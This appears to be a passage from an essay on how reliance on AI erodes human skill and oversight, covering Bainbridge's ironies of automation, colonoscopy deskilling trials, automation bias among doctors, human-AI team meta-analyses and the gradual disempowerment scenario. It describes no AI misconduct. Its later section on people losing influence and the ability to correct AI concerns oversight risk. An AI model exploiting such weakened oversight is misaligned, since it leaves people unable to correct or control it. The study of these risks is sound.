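People could also end up unprepared to take over without any AI deciding that they should be. If AI surpasses doctors and lawyers, as Musk predicts, hospitals and law firms will give it most of the work. The people who have to take over when it fails or correct its errors will then have had little practice.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in process industries, such as chemical production, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to a human operator, who mostly watches the machine and takes over when something goes wrong. An operator who runs a plant by hand every day can bring it to a new setting with a few well-judged adjustments. After years of only watching, he overshoots and can't easily tell whether the plant is misbehaving or he has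 misjudged his own adjustment. His skill has declined, yet the abnormal conditions in which he takes over require more skill than running the plant every day did.

Knowledge also fades without regular use, and Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace practice. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on skills their operators had learned by running plants manually, which later generations would never acquire. Medicine and law may be in a similar position now, since nearly every senior doctor or lawyer who checks an AI's work learned the job without AI.

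Watching a machine is hard too. Even a highly motivated person can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. An automatic alarm helps, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. And if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no better answer to check its decisions against. Bainbridge called checking them "an impossible task", and anyone who has to catch the mistakes of an AI that has surpassed them would face the same problem.

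### Skill after AI arrives

Most of the evidence that AI causes deskilling, or losing a skill by letting a machine do the work, comes from colonoscopy. Doctors use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 very experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced AI software at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not on others. In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, on days when the software was off, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). On days when the software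 was on, the rate was 25.3%, no higher than before it arrived.

The study was observational, and the clinics' caseload also changed during it. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been seeing different patients or working faster, and the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, told the Science Media Centre there were several reasons not to blame AI alone (Science Media Centre España, *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, 2025).

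A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
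| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

*Share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.*

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement with AI was statistically significant. Their last phase came about 17 months after their first, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill. A few of them also did very few examinations in that last phase. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. If so, the Polish doctors may have become less attentive without losing skill, and the effect would wear off once they no longer had AI.

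That would help a human reserve in a long outage, because people would regain their earlier level of performance. It would help less in an emergency that left no time to readjust. Neither study shows what happens after 20 years of using AI.

Students and beginners may be at greater risk, because they have no earlier skill to recover. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment in which people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI help available on request, then alone again. Those who had asked for help did worse once it was gone, and people asked more often when help was cheaper. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose records showed stronger signs of letting AI replace practice generally improved more slowly. This wasn't true of users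 on the rosters of two elite programming contests, perhaps because people who neglect their own skills rarely qualify.

None of this proves that whole professions are losing skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that experiments can measure learning but are small, and that the much larger records of how people use AI don't show what anyone has learned. In the April 2026 trial, the law students who used AI understood legal principles no worse afterwards.

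### Correcting a better machine

Someone with the necessary skill can still fail as a safeguard by trusting the machine too much. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer that one's own check should have rejected. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. Real systems are wrong far less often than these suggestions were, so the experiment shows that experts can be misled, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in clinics.

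An AI can also mislead people by failing to mark a cancer. In a small British study covered by the same review, ten screening readers working without an AI caught a median of 71% of the cancers it had missed, but only 39% when they worked with it. Training may not solve the problem. Doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned worse when researchers planted errors in its advice, although the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Another experiment found that wrong advice did about as much harm when doctors thought it came from a human expert, so the weakness isn't specific to advice from machines.

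More accurate AI can make people less careful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a study in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read résumés less attentively and made worse choices than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

A reviewer can also do harm by trusting the machine too little. Suppose an AI is right in 95% of cases. A reviewer corrects half of its errors but wrongly overturns 5% of its correct answers. If *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* the share of errors the reviewer corrects and *v* the share of correct answers she overturns, the final error rate is

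$$e(1-c)+(1-e)v = 0.05 \times 0.5 + 0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.0725.$$

Her review raises the error rate from 5% to 7.25%, because there are 19 times as many correct answers to spoil as errors to fix. Review reduces errors only if

$$v < \frac{ce}{1-e},$$

which here means overturning fewer than about 2.6% of the correct answers. The limit tightens as the AI improves. For an AI that is right 80% of the time it is 12.5%, and for one that is right 99% of the time it is about 0.5%, or one correct answer in 200.

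*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 doctors on dermatology questions, first alone and then after they saw an answer from an AI system that cites medical sources. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their own mistakes and abandoned 23 right answers.

It is less clear that the doctors would have helped the AI. The published counts imply that the AI was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The doctors ended up with the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases where the AI was wrong, about a third, but with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases where it was right, about 10%. At that rate of correction, they would have made fewer errors than the AI only if the second figure had been below about 5%. The doctors' final answers were therefore wrong in 17.4% of cases, compared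 with 12.5% for the AI alone. The doctors had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, which may have made them reluctant to switch.

Citations made the doctors easier to persuade, whether or not the AI was right. When the doctors were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases where none of the AI's sources seemed to support the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 where at least one did.

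The same pattern appears across many kinds of work. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, teams of people and AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone (Hedges' *g* = −0.23, a difference measured in standard deviations). Compared with the better of the two alone, teams gained 0.46 when people outperformed the AI and lost 0.54 when the AI outperformed people. Musk expects the first situation, in which people are ahead, to end.

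Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. An update limited to generative AI, in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covered 420 papers and found a somewhat larger shortfall (*g* = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). If scores follow a bell curve, this puts the average team at about the 36th percentile of the better performer's results. Only 171 of the 1,955 measurements included the AI working alone. AI agents found the studies and extracted the numbers, and the human checks were small. Part of the shortfall could be a statistical artefact, since the better of two noisy scores tends to be a lucky one. But the result agrees with individual medical trials, including Goh's, in which GPT-4 alone outscored the doctors who used it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a newer trial in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors with AI were not clearly better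 than AI alone.

One exception is a trial of AI for lung pathology. The software's answer was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, but *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports only 12 in which pathologists made their reading worse by adopting the wrong answer. Another is the *AutoAnalysis* update, which found that teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the work, though it can't show that this caused the difference.

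Counting errors also treats them all as equally serious. If each mistake the reviewer catches would have done ten times as much harm as each one she introduces, the limit in the first example rises from 2.6% to 26%, and her review is well worth having. A human safeguard makes most sense for rare decisions with terrible consequences, provided that people can recognise those decisions, and they may not be able to. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, hundreds of American hospitals used a program that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before independent researchers tested it and found that it missed two thirds of cases. Doctors who see one patient at a time can't easily notice a failure like that.

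### Losing influence without a breakdown

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose their influence over society even if nothing breaks and no AI turns hostile. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles one at a time, each step may look sensible, but together the steps would leave these institutions with much less reason to consider what people want. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in a permanent catastrophe.

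Deskilling would make the process harder to reverse. If a government relies on AI to draft its budget, estimate the effects and answer critics, a minister may still be able to refuse to sign. But refusing achieves little if nobody in the ministry can prepare a different budget. The people in this scenario could be healthy, educated and legally in charge, and still be useless as a safeguard. A mild version of this has already happened in California, where a judge signed an order citing invented cases that nobody had checked.

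There is good reason to doubt that people would automatically lose power if they lost economic importance. Pensioners do little paid work in most rich countries, yet politicians court them because they vote. However, their votes count because elections are upheld by officials, judges and soldiers, who expect to be old one day. Machines in the same jobs would uphold elections only if someone had made them do so and could check that they still did.

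People might also notice and resist. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one version of the scenario, in which AI pushes people out of paid work until they can't afford basic necessities. Voters would hardly overlook that, and a government could respond with taxes and payments long before it happened. People would have less reason to object if everyone received a comfortable income and slowly stopped deciding anything.

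*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that such scenarios assume AI progress continues without interruption. Wars, shortages or political revolts could stop it while people still do much of the work. Handing over a task also isn't always a loss of control. A patient who lets a surgeon operate gets what she wants, because she chose the surgeon and can complain afterwards. Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives rather than measurements. They don't claim that the outcome is inevitable, and they call for regulation, international coordination and research to prevent it.

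### What keeping people ready would take

The obvious remedy is regular practice without AI. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impossible. Doctors at the Polish clinics had something close to this practice, though nobody planned it. They did 47% of examinations without AI after it arrived, and detection in those examinations still fell. If AI caused the fall, AI-free days may not be enough by themselves, and doctors may also need to know that someone measures how they do on those days. *Augmentation or erosion?* proposes such audits, though nobody has yet shown that they work.

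Practice without AI can also harm patients. In the Norwegian trial, inexperienced doctors found a polyp in 39.5% of examinations with AI and 31.9% of earlier examinations without it. At those rates, if such doctors worked without AI for 100 of every 1,000 patients, they would miss polyps in about eight people whom the AI would have helped. The trial found no measurable drop in detection when experienced doctors worked without AI.

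Having doctors handle some cases alone to stay in practice adds more mistakes as AI improves. Suppose an AI makes mistakes in 1% of cases and doctors in 10%. If doctors handle 5% of cases alone, the overall error rate rises from 1% to 1.45%, which is 45% more mistakes. A hospital could avoid most of this by having doctors write down their own answer before they see the AI's, as Chanda's did. They would practise on every patient, and patients would still benefit from the AI, but the hospital would have to pay for the extra time. This works for a diagnosis but not for a colonoscopy, where the software marks the screen while the doctor is looking.

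Simulators let people rehearse rare failures without putting patients at risk. A crude simulator is enough to teach the basics of how a system behaves, but teaching fast, accurate reactions requires a realistic one, which is expensive. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so for extreme situations Bainbridge recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies rather than specific responses. She thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least experience on the job. A company under pressure to cut costs will be tempted to spend less on that training.

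Fallback procedures depend on how quickly a system fails and whether it can stop. An office can close for the afternoon, but an aircraft in flight has to stay under control. When a failure unfolds in seconds, no person can take over in time. For such cases, Bainbridge advised making the automatic response reliable or, if that was impossible and failure would be unacceptable, not building the plant. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a growing fault can hide it until it is too late.

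People need tools that work when the computers don't. Operators who are used to computer displays may not know what to do without them, so Bainbridge favoured wiring the most important instruments directly to the plant. A hospital's equivalent would be printed drug doses and patient lists, and a country's would include the spare parts and rare skills needed to restart a power grid. Because a printed list from three years ago may be worse than none, these backups need regular testing.

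Finally, someone must have clear authority to overrule the machine. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch it to manual. The managers presumably saw this as disobedience, though it would also have kept the operators in practice. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that doctors may be liable for a misdiagnosis if they follow a wrong recommendation, and for ignoring a correct one if they reject it. A rule that names who may override or switch off the system, and protects them if they had good reasons at the time, would cost little compared with simulators and extra staff.
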